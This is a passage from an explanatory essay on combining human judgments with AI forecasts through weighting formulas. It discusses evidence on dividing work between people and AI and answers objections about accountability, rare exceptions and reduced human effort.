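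The researchers' three options don't include a formula that merges a radiologist's independent reading with the AI's probability. With enough past cases, such a formula should do at least as well as assigning the case to either one, on any X-ray that a radiologist reads anyway, because assigning a case is the same as giving one of them all the weight. Assigning cases saves time because nobody has to read the X-rays that the AI handles alone, whereas a formula needs a reading of every X-ray on which it uses human judgment.

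A hospital could combine the two methods by asking for a radiologist's reading only when the AI is uncertain, and then merging the two judgments with a formula. Alur and colleagues proposed a similar approach that uses human judgment to distinguish cases that look the same to an algorithm.

There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. Their average g relative to the better of the person or AI alone was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without, but that comparison was one of many, and the experiments also differed in other ways. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both divided questions according to the AI's confidence and found only small gains.

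### Objections to a formula

A formula can produce the combined forecast while a person remains responsible for the decision based on it. This answers the objection that nobody can hold a formula responsible. Loconte and colleagues note strong disapproval of leaving legal decisions to machines, and say that many people therefore want a human to keep responsibility for them. A court could use a formula to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and leave a judge to decide whether that risk justifies jail. The formula also lets people check how much the person's judgment and the model's each counted, which is impossible when a judge weighs them privately.

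This is only a partial answer, because a judge who doubts the combined estimate can still ignore it and may make the same mistakes as before. Taking away that freedom would improve the forecasts but remove the accountability that the objection is about. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that including people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. That is a good reason to measure errors by how serious they are, but it doesn't show that people prevent the serious ones better than a formula does.

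A stronger objection to a fixed formula is that it can't account for rare facts. Suppose a burst pipe closes the museum. The model forecasts 100 visitors, an attendant forecasts none, and a formula that gives the attendant a weight of 0.14 forecasts 86. No fixed weight that suits ordinary days can handle this case, so any sensible system needs a way to make exceptions.

Exceptions are hard to keep rare because people who look for them usually find too many. The museum could require staff to record the fact behind each exception and what the formula would have forecast without it. After a few months, it could compare the errors with and without the exceptions and stop accepting the kinds that made forecasts worse. For yes-or-no decisions, Campagner and colleagues showed that overrides have to be right more than half the time to help, which courts can't easily check for the people they jail.

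The last objection is that people may make less effort if their view is only one input to a formula. An attendant whose forecast gets a weight of 0.14 could reasonably see little point in checking the queue. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* is somewhat reassuring, since its subtitle states that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. But people who are willing to use an algorithm may still not take care over the judgment they contribute to it.

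The harm from reduced effort depends on what people stop doing. In the running example with an error correlation of 0.5, suppose carelessness adds random error and raises the attendant's error SD from 15 to 20. With the weights re-estimated, the combined RMSE rises only from 9.82 to 9.91, still slightly below the model's 10. If attendants stop looking at the queue, their judgments may add nothing to the model's forecast. An organisation that records people's judgments separately can measure how much they improve the combined forecast and reward people for it, which it can't do if it keeps only the final decision.
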